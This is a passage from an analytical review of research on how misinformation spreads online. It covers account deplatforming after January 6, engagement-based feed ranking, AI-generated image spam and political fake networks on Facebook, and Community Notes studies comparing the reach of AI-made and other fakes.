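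Among the people in Baribi-Bartov and colleagues' sample who shared at least three fake news links, about 17% were supersharers. So the evidence doesn't really show that AI images come from a broader group of people than fake news does.

Chen and colleagues counted all AI-made images, including jokes and campaign art, so their results don't show that the images were deceptive. They identified 128 image superspreaders, the top 1% by h-index among the more active users who had shared AI images. Of these, 82.8% paid for X Premium, which gives users priority in replies and searches. The superspreaders may have got more retweets because they paid for visibility, or they may have paid because they already had an audience.

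### What happened when Twitter removed 70,000 accounts

On 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, Twitter banned President Trump and removed about 70,000 other accounts. In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024), McCabe and colleagues examined whether misinformation fell overall, whether users who had not been removed shared less of it, and whether some of the people who spread it left by choice. They followed more than 500,000 users from June 2020 to February 2021, according to Miller and Hendrix's *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (2024).

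After Twitter removed the accounts, the daily percentage of tweets and retweets that linked to misinformation sites dropped sharply. Followers of the removed accounts shared less misinformation, which suggests that they did not simply find the same stories elsewhere. Other users who had regularly spread false claims, such as supporters of the QAnon conspiracy theory, left Twitter voluntarily.

But McCabe and colleagues could not reliably estimate the size of the effect, because so much else was happening. The attack itself may have put some people off sharing claims about a stolen election, and those claims had less purpose once Congress had certified the result. Misinformation had fallen right after the 2016 election but stayed high after the 2020 election until 6 January, so it might have fallen in January even if Twitter had done nothing. Manoel Ribeiro, who studies content moderation,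 told Miller and Hendrix that more sharing on other platforms might have offset the reduction on Twitter.

Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, addressed part of this problem by comparing Twitter with Reddit. They followed surveyed Twitter users and matched them with Reddit accounts that had behaved similarly before the removals. Reddit users saw the same news from Washington, but Twitter's removals didn't affect them directly. On Twitter, the news people shared immediately became more partisan, by roughly the distance between the *Washington Post* and *HuffPost*, then drifted back toward the center over the following year. Neither change appeared on Reddit, so the removals probably did affect the people who stayed on Twitter, at first for the worse. However, the study measured the political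 slant of the news, not whether it was false.

The strongest evidence against removals comes from a longer study. In *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) analyzed over 400 million tweets about COVID vaccines from February 2020 to December 2022. They sorted accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom, forecast each community's activity from its earlier trend, and compared the forecasts with what happened. The table covers three right-wing communities from March 2021, when Twitter also began suspending accounts that repeatedly posted medical misinformation. To make the odds ratios easier to read, it shows what each would mean for a community forecast to post 10% of the tweets.

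| Community | Odds ratio for its share of tweets | Share if the forecast was 10% | Change in retweets per follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing leaders, including Trump | 0.36 | 4% | +16% |
| Right-wing influencers | 3.58 | 28% | +12% |
| Right-wing commentators | 2.74 | 23% | +88% |

The community that lost Trump's account went quiet, but related communities became much more active, and followers retweeted all three communities more readily. Over the whole period, the share of tweets from communities skeptical of vaccines rose from roughly 25% to 60%. Broniatowski and colleagues think Twitter is hard to moderate because anyone can retweet anyone, so a removed account's audience can easily move to a similar account.

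We would expect this if demand for a certain kind of content keeps it spreading no matter who posts it. But the study can't establish that the removals caused the increase, and Broniatowski and colleagues avoid claiming this. The forecasts were based on the period before the vaccine rollout, and a community's share of tweets can rise because other people lose interest. The arguments over vaccine mandates, for example, could have kept skeptics tweeting long after most vaccinated people had moved on. The researchers consider this kind of explanation implausible, because the event would have had to begin at the right time, affect only one side and last for two years. A series of events with this combined effect would be less implausible than a single one.

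The two studies of misinformation may both be right. McCabe and colleagues looked at all kinds of political misinformation for a few weeks after the removals, and Broniatowski and colleagues looked at vaccines for almost two years. Removing accounts could reduce misinformation at first and have less effect later, as other accounts attract the audience.

Platforms also tend not to suspend the accounts with the largest audiences. About 20% of the 250 superspreaders that DeVerna and colleagues examined had a verification badge, but only 3% of those that Twitter suspended did. Twitter had suspended 23% of the supersharers that Baribi-Bartov and colleagues studied by December 2021, mostly in January of that year, after the election.

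There is less evidence about accounts that return. *I'll be back* (2021), a study of accounts that Twitter had suspended and then restored, found that the emotional tone of their tweets was similar before and after the suspension. Broniatowski and colleagues report that when Twitter reinstated Trump's account in November 2022, his community regained part of its lost share of vaccine tweets. But their data end a few weeks later, and Twitter also stopped enforcing its rules on medical misinformation that November.

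### Would these accounts succeed with any content?

A platform can deal with 2,107 people more easily than with 664,391, so targeting the few accounts that spread most false content is efficient. But this concentration doesn't show that those accounts would reach as many people whatever they posted. DeVerna and colleagues' best rankings don't separate the appeal of an account's usual content from the size of its audience, and neither do the studies that predicted reach from an author's past success.

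Studies of removals can't separate the effect of an account's audience from the effect of its content either, because a ban removes both. A better test would keep the accounts and change what they post. Nobody has run that experiment on superspreaders, but Grinberg and colleagues estimated how often ordinary voters shared a political link after an account they followed had posted it. People shared links from sites that matched their own politics at about the same rate whether or not the site was a fake news site. They were generally less likely to share links from the other side, although conservatives shared real news from both sides at similar rates.

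This suggests that a story's political slant matters more to an audience than whether it comes from a fake news site. (Vosoughi and colleagues found an advantage for falsehood, but they compared individual fact-checked claims, not websites.) A pundit with conservative followers could probably replace one false story about a Democratic politician with another and lose few retweets, but would probably lose more by replacing it with a story praising the politician.

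The pundit might reach about as many people with an equally unflattering true story. In 2020, about five in six of the political links that supersharers posted came from sites that Baribi-Bartov and colleagues did not class as fake news. If supersharers who lost access to a false story shared a true one instead, their reach might hardly change, but fewer people would be misinformed.

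## Reach without followers: how feed ranking changes the question

Most of the studies so far tracked posts as they spread from an account to its followers, and from them to their own followers. Posts largely spread that way on Twitter in 2012. But platforms now fill much of people's feeds with posts from accounts they don't follow, so a post can reach a million people with hardly any reposts and without a large account posting or sharing it.

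TikTok's main page, For You, picks videos according to what a user has watched before, whether or not the user follows the people who posted them. Facebook planned a similar change in 2022 to compete with TikTok (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024, *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*). A feed like this could give content much more influence over reach, because the software can select posts from strangers based on how people respond to them.

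### From a shortlist to a large audience

No platform could score every new post for every user, so the software first draws up a shortlist for each person, a step engineers call *candidate selection*. The shortlist typically contains recent posts from accounts the person follows and posts that people with similar habits have liked.

The software then predicts how the person would react to each post on the list. Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

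The ranking system combines these predictions into a score and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top of the feed. Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 10. If someone has a 10% chance of liking a pretty photograph and a 0.1% chance of replying to it, the photograph scores 0.11. An infuriating one with a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.24, so it appears first.

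Nobody has reacted to a new post yet, so the first predictions have to rely on what it contains and who posted it. Its first viewers serve as a *trial audience*, whether the platform chooses them for this purpose or learns from whoever happens to see the post. If they respond well, the software shows the post to more people and updates its predictions again, but it stops spreading the post if they scroll past.

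Small differences in content can matter a lot when a feed ranks posts by engagement. Suppose two accounts with no followers each post a picture, and about 4% of viewers engage with the first and 5% with the second. The platform shows each picture to 300 strangers. If at least 5% of them engage, it shows the picture to 3,000 more, and if at least 5% of those engage, to a mass audience.

| | Picture that engages 4% of viewers | Picture that engages 5% |
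|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the trial with 300 people | 22% | 54% |
| Chance of then passing the trial with 3,000 | 0.4% | 51% |
| Chance of reaching a mass audience | Less than 0.1% | 27% |

The weaker picture can easily get through the small trial by luck, but it almost never gets through the large one. The stronger picture is a quarter more engaging, yet it reaches a mass audience hundreds of times as often. In the branching formula, making a post a quarter more shareable increases the average cascade by only 8% when *r* is 0.23. In real feeds, posts compete with each other and the software tailors its choices to each person, so there is no fixed pass mark and the contrast will usually be less extreme.

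Viewers can also increase a post's reach without sharing it. Watching a video twice, for example, makes the feed more likely to show it to strangers. Shareability is therefore only part of what makes content succeed in a ranked feed.

### How much people see from strangers

DiResta and Goldstein used Meta's quarterly reports to track the share of Facebook feed views that went to recommended posts from sources the viewer had no connection to. They found that it had tripled in just over two years. It has since grown by half.

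Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and had them install a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feeds. The researchers compared these with the ten tweets each person would have seen in a chronological feed of the accounts they followed.

| Platform and date | What the figure covers | Share from accounts the viewer didn't follow |
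|---|---|---|
| Facebook, second quarter of 2021 | Feed views | 8% |
| Facebook, third quarter of 2023 | Feed views | 24% |
| Facebook, second quarter of 2026 | Feed views | 36.6% |
| Twitter, February 2023, ranked | First ten tweets | 43% |
| Twitter, February 2023, chronological | First ten tweets | 31% |

Ranking raised the share of tweets from strangers by about 12 percentage points. Much of the rest presumably came from retweets by accounts people followed, which would explain why the share was also high in the chronological feed. When a friend shares a stranger's post, Facebook counts it as coming from the friend, so its percentages aren't comparable with Twitter's.

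New users depend most on recommendations because they don't follow anyone yet. A study of new YouTube users found that more than 20% of the videos they were shown were "AI slop", or low-quality AI-made material, according to a December 2025 *Guardian* report cited by Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues. Slop isn't necessarily false, but the figure suggests that AI-made videos can reach people who don't follow their makers.

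### What Twitter's ranking favored

An account that a viewer doesn't follow may still have millions of followers, but Twitter's ranking didn't simply favor the most prominent accounts. In the ranked feeds that Milli and colleagues collected, the median tweet came from an author with about 93,000 followers, compared with 140,000 in the chronological feeds. Authors in the ranked feeds were also less likely to have a verification badge (39% against 50%), which Twitter then gave to notable people and organizations.

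But ranking did little to help the smallest accounts. In both kinds of feed, only about one tweet in 20 came from an author with fewer than 500 followers. The average number of followers was higher in the ranked feeds, at 4.9 million against 3.9 million, because a few enormous accounts raised the average.

Some large accounts nearly disappeared from the ranked feeds. The news agency Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds and 14 times in the ranked ones, while an account called vidsthatgohard went from 6 appearances to 103. Milli and colleagues think news outlets lost out because they post often, which fills a chronological feed but not a ranked one. Whatever the reason, having millions of followers didn't secure Reuters a place near the top of those followers' feeds.

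The biggest exception was Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, whose account appeared 151 times in the chronological feeds and 1,387 times in the ranked ones, more than four times as often as any other account. The technology newsletter Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had deployed code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. The researchers thought the amplification was abnormally high, but the data can't show whether Twitter had deployed such code. A platform can boost an account this way, and the account's reach would then depend on who owned it, regardless of what it posted.

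Participants also judged that 26% of the tweets in the ranked feeds expressed at least some anger, compared with 18% in the chronological feeds. Among political tweets, the figures for anger were 62% and 52%, and those for hostility toward political opponents were 44% and 37%. Participants said they didn't want to see 22% of the political tweets in their ranked feeds, compared with 16% in their chronological ones.

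This suggests that anger improves a post's chance of appearing in a ranked feed, which would help anyone who makes up outrageous stories. However, the two feeds contained different authors as well as different tweets, so the software may have been selecting accounts that were usually angry rather than the angriest tweets from each account. Milli and colleagues also didn't check whether the tweets were true, and X has changed a lot since early 2023.

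### AI-generated images on Facebook

The best-documented case of AI content in recommended feeds involves Facebook pages that posted AI-generated images of subjects such as kitchens, log cabins and Jesus. DiResta and Goldstein studied 120 pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images, usually without saying so. Spammers ran some of the pages to draw people to websites full of advertisements. Scammers ran others to sell products that didn't exist or to collect personal details. A third group seemed to want only an audience. The median page had 71,000 followers in March 2024.

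Many of the images showed a person beside something they had supposedly made, such as a cake or a wood carving, with a caption asking for encouragement. Commenters often congratulated the imaginary artist. One page used the caption "Made it with my own hands!" for a picture of Jesus as a crab, worshiped by other crabs, and got 209,000 reactions, comments and shares. Several less unusual images each got around a million.

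Researchers normally couldn't see how many views a Facebook post got, unless it was one of the 20 most viewed posts in Meta's quarterly reports. In the third quarter of 2023, one of those posts was an apparently AI-generated picture of a kitchen, with 40 million views and 1.9 million interactions. Even if the page that posted it had ten times as many followers as the median page in the study, each follower would have had to see the picture 56 times to account for all the views. Nearly all the views must therefore have come from people who didn't follow the page.

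Some of these views will have come from people sharing the picture with friends. DiResta and Goldstein only "suspect" that recommendation drove the high engagement. They cite the rise in recommended posts on Facebook and their own experience. After they clicked on a few AI images, their feeds began to fill with more from pages they didn't follow. Two colleagues had seen such images in their feeds before they knew about the research. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show what share of any post's views came from recommendation.

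The sample also favors successful pages. The researchers found pages by searching for repeated captions, following up user complaints and looking at what Facebook recommended to them. These methods would mostly miss pages whose AI images nobody noticed, so the study can't show how often AI images reach a large audience or whether they do better than photographs.

AI images might increase a page's reach even if they have no special appeal, because they are so cheap to make. On a feed that shows posts only to followers, a page's thousandth picture goes to the same people as its first. On a feed that tries posts out on strangers, each picture is a new chance. If one picture in a thousand takes off, a page that posts ten has a 1% chance of a hit, and one that posts a thousand has a 63% chance. Several of the older pages did post more often once AI image generators became widely available. They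 also switched from links to pictures, perhaps because their owners believed that Facebook's ranking preferred them. (Twitter's ranked feeds contained far fewer links than its chronological ones, so they may have been right about ranking in general.)

None of this requires AI, though. DiResta and Goldstein recall the Macedonian teenagers who made money from fake news in 2016. They used eye-catching stories to attract Facebook users to their websites, and Facebook's algorithm also promoted the stories. The teenagers wrote or copied these stories without AI, and spammers can steal photographs instead of generating images.

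### From log cabins to immigration

People have since used much the same methods for political content. *Hate for profit* (2025), an investigation by the British think tank ISD with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, describes a network of 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups run from Sri Lanka. They posed as patriotic British communities and posted mostly against migrants, often with AI-generated pictures and videos. The network had 1.6 million followers and group members by November 2025, although most of the pages and groups had been created or repurposed since that April.

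The motive seems to have been money, since Meta pays some creators according to how their posts perform. Some of the pages occasionally posted in favor of immigration. An operator in Sri Lanka ran an online academy that taught the method and told students that political subjects were most likely to go viral quickly. The operator also claimed that AI-made videos go viral up to ten times faster than other content, but had a reason to say so, since the academy sold lessons in making them.

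The network's most viewed post got 23,000 shares and 8.3 million views, about five times the network's total following. If every follower and group member saw it once, each share would have had to bring in another 290 views to make up the difference, which seems like a lot for ordinary users. Recommendation probably explains much of the gap, but other factors may also have contributed. Some people will have seen the post more than once, 56 of the pages bought advertisements, and two politicians from the Reform UK party shared some of the network's content.

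That post showed a real anti-migrant rally in London, not an AI-generated scene. The most popular AI-generated image, of soldiers at the cliffs of Dover, got 123,000 likes, so AI content could succeed too. But the network's biggest hit depended on good timing and a subject many people in Britain already cared about.

AAP FactCheck's *Foreign Facebook page using AI-generated women to stir immigration outrage* describes a similar page called Inside Australia, also run from Sri Lanka, that posted videos of AI-generated young women denouncing immigration at protests. Some of the videos had more than a million views, and many commenters seemed to think the women were real. Jackson (2025), in *The AI avatars rallying Australians to their cause*, found a wave of such videos promoting anti-immigration marches and claims of election rigging.

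In May 2026, the BBC and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism traced a wave of anti-immigration AI videos to fakers overseas. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite the investigation as an example of how platforms' payments reward people for posting on divisive subjects, even if they don't care about them. In September, Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) reported on another set of AI videos.

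In all these cases, people with no standing in a country's politics found a large audience there. This is evidence against the view that reach depends on who posts, at least if that means being famous or well connected. But prominent accounts still draw some of the largest audiences for AI fakes. A retired general who had led US Special Operations Command shared an AI-altered picture of the shooting of Alex Pretti, a protester, in Minneapolis in January 2026. The post got more than nine million views, according to Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues.

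### Position in another form

Recommendation may make followers less important, but who posts can still matter, because the software has to predict how people will respond to a new post, and the account's record is one of the best clues it has. In the Twitter studies, how often an author's earlier posts had been retweeted predicted the next post's success better than anything researchers knew about its content. Any system that learns to predict engagement will probably rely on the author's record too, unless its engineers exclude it.

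Suppose the software estimates how engaging a post is by combining viewers' reactions with the account's past average, and gives that average the same weight as the reactions of 1,000 viewers. (This is an illustration, not any platform's formula.) Two accounts post the same picture, and 3% of each account's viewers engage with it. The first account's earlier posts engaged 5% of viewers, and the second's engaged 1%.

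| | Estimate for the account with the good record | Estimate for the account with the poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone sees the picture | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| After 300 viewers | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| After 10,000 viewers | 3.2% | 2.8% |

After 10,000 viewers, the two estimates are almost the same, and the account hardly matters. But if the platform stops showing posts whose estimate is below 2% after 300 viewers, the second account's picture will never reach 10,000. An account's record can therefore determine which posts get enough viewers for their further reach to depend on the content.

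Platforms can also favor accounts directly, as X does with its paying subscribers.

Spammers seem to value established pages. Of the 120 pages in DiResta and Goldstein's study, 46 had changed their names, often switching to an entirely different subject, and some were stolen. A touring band called Rock the Nation USA lost control of its page in December 2023, when the page had about 9,400 followers. The page became "Life Nature", started posting AI images and gained 328,900 followers in a week. Its second post under the new name got more than 32,000 likes. The Sri Lankan network included a page that had once belonged to a Mexican church.

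It isn't clear why the thieves wanted these pages. An old page may do better in the feed ranking, or it may look more trustworthy to visitors. Some of the new followers may also be fake, since some pages gained huge numbers of them before posting anything that could have attracted so many.

Still, a good record is much easier to get than fame. Someone who can produce hundreds of pictures and make more of whatever works can build one in a few months. The slower effect of content, which studies of single posts tend to miss, therefore matters more on a ranked feed than it did on Twitter in 2012.

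### Telling the two explanations apart

View counts can't show whether a recommended post succeeded because of its content or its account's record. Comparisons between posts could.

| Comparison | If content matters most | If the account's record matters most |
|---|---|---|
| New and established pages post the same picture | They reach similar numbers of strangers | The established pages reach far more |
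| One page posts many different pictures | Reach varies widely, and the best pictures also do well on other pages | Reach stays close to the page's usual level |
| An established page switches to a new subject | It soon does no better than new pages on that subject | Its advantage lasts |

Chance would make all of these results noisy. Identical photos spread very differently on Facebook in 2013, and the same songs varied widely in popularity in the Music Lab, so researchers would need many copies of each picture and many pages of each kind. They would also need to count followers' views separately from strangers' views, because an established page will reach more people through its followers even if its record doesn't affect recommendations.

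A platform could run a cleaner test by hiding the account's record from the ranking software for a random sample of posts. If those posts reached about as many strangers as the rest, and the same kinds of posts did well in both groups, the record would matter little.

Outside researchers rarely have the data for these comparisons, but they could use stolen pages to run a rough version of the third. They could post the images from a page like Life Nature on a new page and see how many strangers respond. If the new page did just as well, stealing a band's page would have gained the spammers very little in the ranking.

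## How far AI-made misinformation travels compared with other misinformation

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) uses Community Notes to compare the reach of AI-made misinformation on X with that of other misinformation. Community Notes are corrections that users can add to misleading posts. They appear only if enough other users rate them helpful, including people who tend to disagree with each other.

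The study collected 82,076 posts that had received a helpful note between January 2023 and January 2025. It used a language model to identify AI-made posts from the text of the notes, not the posts themselves, and counted a post as AI-made if at least one helpful note described it that way. This gave 6,024 AI-made posts, or 7.3% of the total. As a check, three people picked the post that seemed more likely to be AI-made in each of 100 pairs. Their choices matched the model's labels 92% of the time.

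| Average per post | AI-made | Other | Difference | Difference after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's followers | 596,041 | 881,884 | −32% | |
| Impressions | 2.80 million | 2.00 million | +40% | +12% |
| Reposts | 1,621 | 1,387 | +17% | +16% |
| Likes | 14,320 | 9,688 | +48% | +19% |

The AI-made posts spread further even though the accounts that posted them had fewer followers on average. But the two groups of posts also differed in other ways, any of which could have affected how far they spread. About 87% of the AI-made posts included a picture, video or animation, compared with 70% of the others, and the AI-made posts were more often about entertainment and less often about politics or health.

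Drolsbach and colleagues used a regression to separate these influences. Their model multiplies a baseline number of reposts by a factor for each characteristic of the post and its author. For example, an image multiplies the expected reposts by 1.30 and a video by 1.46, compared with having no media. They fitted all the factors together to the 82,076 posts. In the fitted model, an AI-made fake is expected to get 1.16 times as many reposts and 1.12 times as many impressions as a non-AI fake from the same month with the same topic, tone, type of media, believability and harmfulness, by an author with the same number of followers, account age and verification status.

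The gap in impressions shrank from 40% to 12%, probably in part because of subject matter. In one version of the regression, political posts got about 55% fewer impressions than posts in the catch-all "other" category, and AI-made posts were less often political. The 12% gap falls to 10% if the sample includes only posts that the language model labelled with high confidence, and rises to 20% if the regression also accounts for whether the note writers had ticked a box for manipulated media.

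The controls may hide part of AI's effect on how far misinformation spreads. Someone with an image generator can post a picture where they would otherwise have posted a sentence, and the regression attributes the extra reach to the picture, not to AI.

The model also barely adjusts for differences in followers between small and fairly large accounts. It seems to use the plain number of followers, so the step from 1,000 followers to a million counts for much less than the step from one million to 20 million. With the published coefficients, going from 1,000 followers to a million would raise expected impressions by only about 3%, which is hard to believe. A better adjustment might increase the estimated advantage of AI-made posts, since they came from smaller accounts.

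Even so, some differences between accounts mattered much more than whether the misinformation was AI-made. In the same version of the model, a verified account got 89% more impressions than a similar unverified one, though fewer reposts.

### More views or more sharing?

People who saw an AI-made fake seem to have been hardly more likely to share it than people who saw a similar fake of another kind. After controls, AI-made posts had 16% more reposts, but they also had 12% more impressions, which works out to about 3% more reposts per impression. The two alternative versions of the model give between zero and 6%. These estimates are rough because they are ratios of averages. Before controls, AI-made posts averaged 5.8 reposts per 10,000 impressions and the others 6.9, so viewers shared the AI-made ones somewhat less often.

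Under the branching formula, a 3% advantage in shareability would increase total views by only 1% if *r*, the average number of further posts that each post sets off, is 0.23. It would produce the full 12% increase only if *r* were about 0.77. Unless these posts spread through unusually long chains, most of the extra views must have come from something other than viewers' greater willingness to share.

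Feed ranking is one possible explanation. After controls, AI-made posts got about 6% more likes per impression, and a system that responds to likes would show them to more people. Amplifiers may also have chosen to share them more often. Drolsbach and colleagues didn't have data on where each view came from, so they couldn't test either explanation.

### The most viral 1%

*The Synthetic Media Shift* also found an advantage for AI-made content. It counts a post as viral if it is in the top 1% for its month and type of media. Its dataset, CONVEX, contains over 150,000 pairs of notes and posts from X, all involving images or videos. The researchers divided the posts into miscaptioned content (real pictures with a false description), edited content and AI-made content. The dataset includes posts whose notes were never rated helpful, so it is less selective than Drolsbach and colleagues' sample.

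To compare the categories, they calculated a *virality share*, which is a category's share of viral posts divided by its share of all posts. If AI-made images are 16% of all images and 25% of viral ones, their virality share is about 1.56. A value of 1 means that a category's posts go viral at the same rate as posts overall.

| Category | Share of images | Virality share, images | Share of videos | Virality share, videos |
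|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 0.91 | 75.6% | 0.97 |
| Edited | 23.3% | 1.02 | 9.3% | 1.13 |
| AI-made | 16.3% | 1.56 | 12.8% | 1.25 |

Few AI-made images went viral. The rate was about 1.56%, compared with about 1% for all images, by definition. The monthly figures are erratic because the top 1% in a typical month is only about 20 images, and one more AI-made image among them would raise that month's virality share by about 0.3. But AI-made content was overrepresented in most months, so a few lucky posts can't explain the whole pattern.

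The virality share doesn't control for authors' follower counts or the images' subjects, although the researchers had collected data on authors. If larger accounts posted the AI-made images, or if those images were more often about entertainment, any extra reach that resulted would look like an advantage of AI.

The measure may also reflect popularity more than spread, because likes count as much as reposts and replies and greatly outnumber them. The AI-made posts in Drolsbach and colleagues' data got about nine likes for every repost. When the researchers put likes, reposts and replies on a common scale, AI-made content attracted relatively more likes, which they call passive engagement, while miscaptioned content attracted relatively more reposts and replies. Some AI-made images may have entered the top 1% because people enjoyed looking at them, even if they didn't share them unusually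 often.

The findings of the two studies agree, but the studies are not independent. Both use Community Notes and labels from Google's Gemma 3 model, and their samples overlap by two years. Any bias in which posts receive notes would affect both.

### Why small accounts can look viral

A post can enter these datasets only if somebody notices it and writes a note about it. Very few posts on X get as many impressions as the average post in Drolsbach and colleagues' sample, which had over two million, more than twice the average number of followers.

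How large the typical spreader's account appears to be also depends on who selects the posts for checking. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) compares posts that received notes with posts to which other users had replied with a link to a fact-check. The accounts behind the posts with notes averaged 3.4 million followers, compared with 0.7 million for the other group. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022) similarly reports that ordinary users mostly checked posts by large accounts, while professional fact-checkers mostly checked rumors from smaller ones.

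Suppose 1,000 small accounts and 1,000 large ones each post a false picture. In both groups, one picture in 100 gets 20 views per follower, and the rest get one view per follower. Someone writes a note only if a picture reaches 100,000 views.

| | Small accounts | Large accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of each account | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Views of an ordinary picture | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
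| Views of a hit | 200,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Pictures that get a note | 10 | 1,000 |
| Average views per follower, all pictures | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Average views per follower, pictures with a note | 20 | 1.19 |

A researcher who sees only the pictures with notes would conclude that the small accounts' pictures are 17 times as viral for the size of their audience as the large accounts' pictures, even though they are no more appealing. The researcher sees none of the small accounts' 990 failures. So when a dataset of this kind shows small accounts with viral content, the pattern may come entirely from how posts got into the dataset.

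It would also make follower counts look less important than they are, because small accounts appear in the data only when they have done unusually well. That could be another reason follower counts have so little effect in Drolsbach and colleagues' regression.

If AI-made posts and others need the same number of views to attract a note, this effect leaves out unpopular posts of both kinds equally, so it can't explain why AI-made posts did better than others from accounts of the same size. But the two kinds may need different numbers of views. Suppose there are four AI-made fakes and four other fakes, all from similar accounts, and the four in each group get 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 views. If the other fakes attract a note at 100,000 views, three enter the dataset, with an average of 233,000 views. If AI-made fakes attract one only at 200,000, two enter, with an average of 300,000.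 The AI-made fakes then appear to have a 29% advantage, although both groups got the same number of views. That is larger than the 12% advantage that Drolsbach and colleagues estimated.

AI-made fakes might well need more views than other misinformation before someone adds a note correcting them. The AI-made posts in the sample were more often harmless, and people have less reason to correct a silly picture than a dangerous health claim, unless the picture is widely seen. In the CONVEX data, AI-made images also took longer to get their first note, with a median of 11.7 hours compared with 9.4 for miscaptioned images. The delay gives them more time to spread uncorrected, and earlier research found that engagement falls once a helpful note appears.

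On the other hand, once someone has written a note, users are more likely to agree that it is helpful if the video is AI-made than if it is miscaptioned. About 36% of AI-made videos got a note on which raters reached agreement, compared with 30% of miscaptioned ones. AI-made videos with modest audiences can therefore enter a sample like Drolsbach and colleagues' more easily, which would lower the average reach of AI-made videos. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so the true advantage of AI-made posts could be higher or lower than the estimates, or even zero.

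Both studies' labels also depend on people recognizing AI content. A convincing AI-made picture may get no note, or a note that calls the claim false without mentioning AI, in which case it counts as ordinary misinformation. Gemma 3 detected 82% of the AI-made images from early 2023 in the CONVEX data but only 62% of those from late 2025. If people have also become worse at recognizing AI-made images, the measured advantage increasingly describes only the fakes they can still spot.

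Neither study compares AI-made fakes with other fakes from the same account. That comparison would remove many of these problems, just as comparing two tweets by the same author did in research on wording.

### Instagram images chosen by keyword

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Meme Is the Message*, found no general advantage for AI-made images. They used keyword searches to collect 239,526 Instagram images about the US presidential election, posted between April and August 2024. Because they searched by keyword, the sample wasn't limited to images that fact-checkers had reviewed. They identified AI-made images with an OpenAI detection tool and memes with a language model.

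An account's follower count was the strongest predictor of likes and comments. With follower count held constant, AI-made images got less engagement than other images, while memes got more. AI-made memes did better than the separate effects of AI and the meme format would predict. Chang and colleagues think this is because a meme needs a person to choose the picture and connect it to something the audience already knows.

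These results don't contradict the findings from X, since most of the Instagram images weren't misinformation and the researchers measured likes and comments instead of views. AI may help falsehoods but not campaign art. But the results make it less likely that people simply prefer AI-made pictures. They also suggest that small accounts aren't always the main users of AI, since AI-made images were about 8.4% of what 139 leading accounts posted, compared with 5.2% for all accounts.

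### A Reddit study with built-in answers

*When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025) makes the most dramatic claim about how far AI-made misinformation spreads. The study covered 5,660 posts in five Reddit communities and grouped copies of the same image into 1,804 cascades. Cascades that combined misinformation with AI-made images averaged 27 posts, compared with two to five for the other types. Their average structural virality was 7.1, which suggests that they spread from person to person.

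The shape of these cascades comes largely from the method. Reddit usually doesn't record where someone got an image. When posts weren't explicitly linked, the researchers assumed each one came from the post immediately before it in time. If 26 people copied an image from the first post, the true structural virality would be 1.9, but this rule would produce a single chain with a structural virality of 9.3. In the published averages, depth is exactly one less than size for every type of content, as it would be if all the cascades were chains. The cascades that combined misinformation with AI lasted about 19 months on average, so many of the later posters may never have seen the post before theirs.

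Chauhan and colleagues also reported that their model predicted which cascades would go viral with a score of 0.998, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The strongest predictors were the number of posts that software had flagged as misinformation and the number flagged as AI-made. But a cascade with 20 flagged posts must have at least 20 posts, so these counts partly reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

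The same problem could explain why the cascades with both flags were so large. Suppose software randomly flags 10% of posts as misinformation and 10% as AI-made, and a cascade belongs in the combined group if each flag appears at least once. Only about 4% of two-post cascades would qualify, compared with 89% of 27-post cascades. The combined group would therefore consist mostly of large cascades, even though the flags were random.

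The figures for individual posts avoid these problems, and they show no advantage for AI-made images. Among posts flagged as misinformation, those with AI-made images had an average score (which Reddit calculates from upvotes) of about 23,000, compared with 35,600 for the rest. Among posts that weren't flagged, the averages were about 1,800 with AI-made images and 6,300 without. However, the comparison doesn't control for which community a post appeared in, and AI-made images may have been more common in small communities. People who checked a sample also disagreed with about a fifth of the misinformation flags.

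### Similar reach, different potential for harm

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied only content that was or might have been AI-made, so their 112 British cases can't show whether AI-made fakes travel further than others. AI was certainly involved in only 33 of the cases. They are still useful for judging what more reach would mean. The most viewed, an image of a protest in Turkey, had more than 11 million views.

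Most of the items that passed a million views had little or no potential for harm, as did most of the 112 overall, so widely viewed items don't seem to have been much more likely to be harmful. An AI-made image of masked men carrying axes in a Birmingham hospital, which Elon Musk shared, got 1.7 million views, about as many as the cruise ship video that few people believed. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that the hospital image could help to trigger or justify violence. They also thought that an image of police officers kneeling before a group of Muslims could contribute to a loss of trust in the police, though it had only about 160,000 views.

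In Drolsbach and colleagues' data, a language model rated 77% of the AI-made posts as having low believability, compared with 62% of the others. The model was told that users had flagged all the posts as misleading, so it probably underrated their believability, but this should have affected both groups. Although the ratings are judgments of what a post could do rather than measurements of what it did, they suggest that 12% more impressions needn't mean 12% more harm.

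### AI-written text

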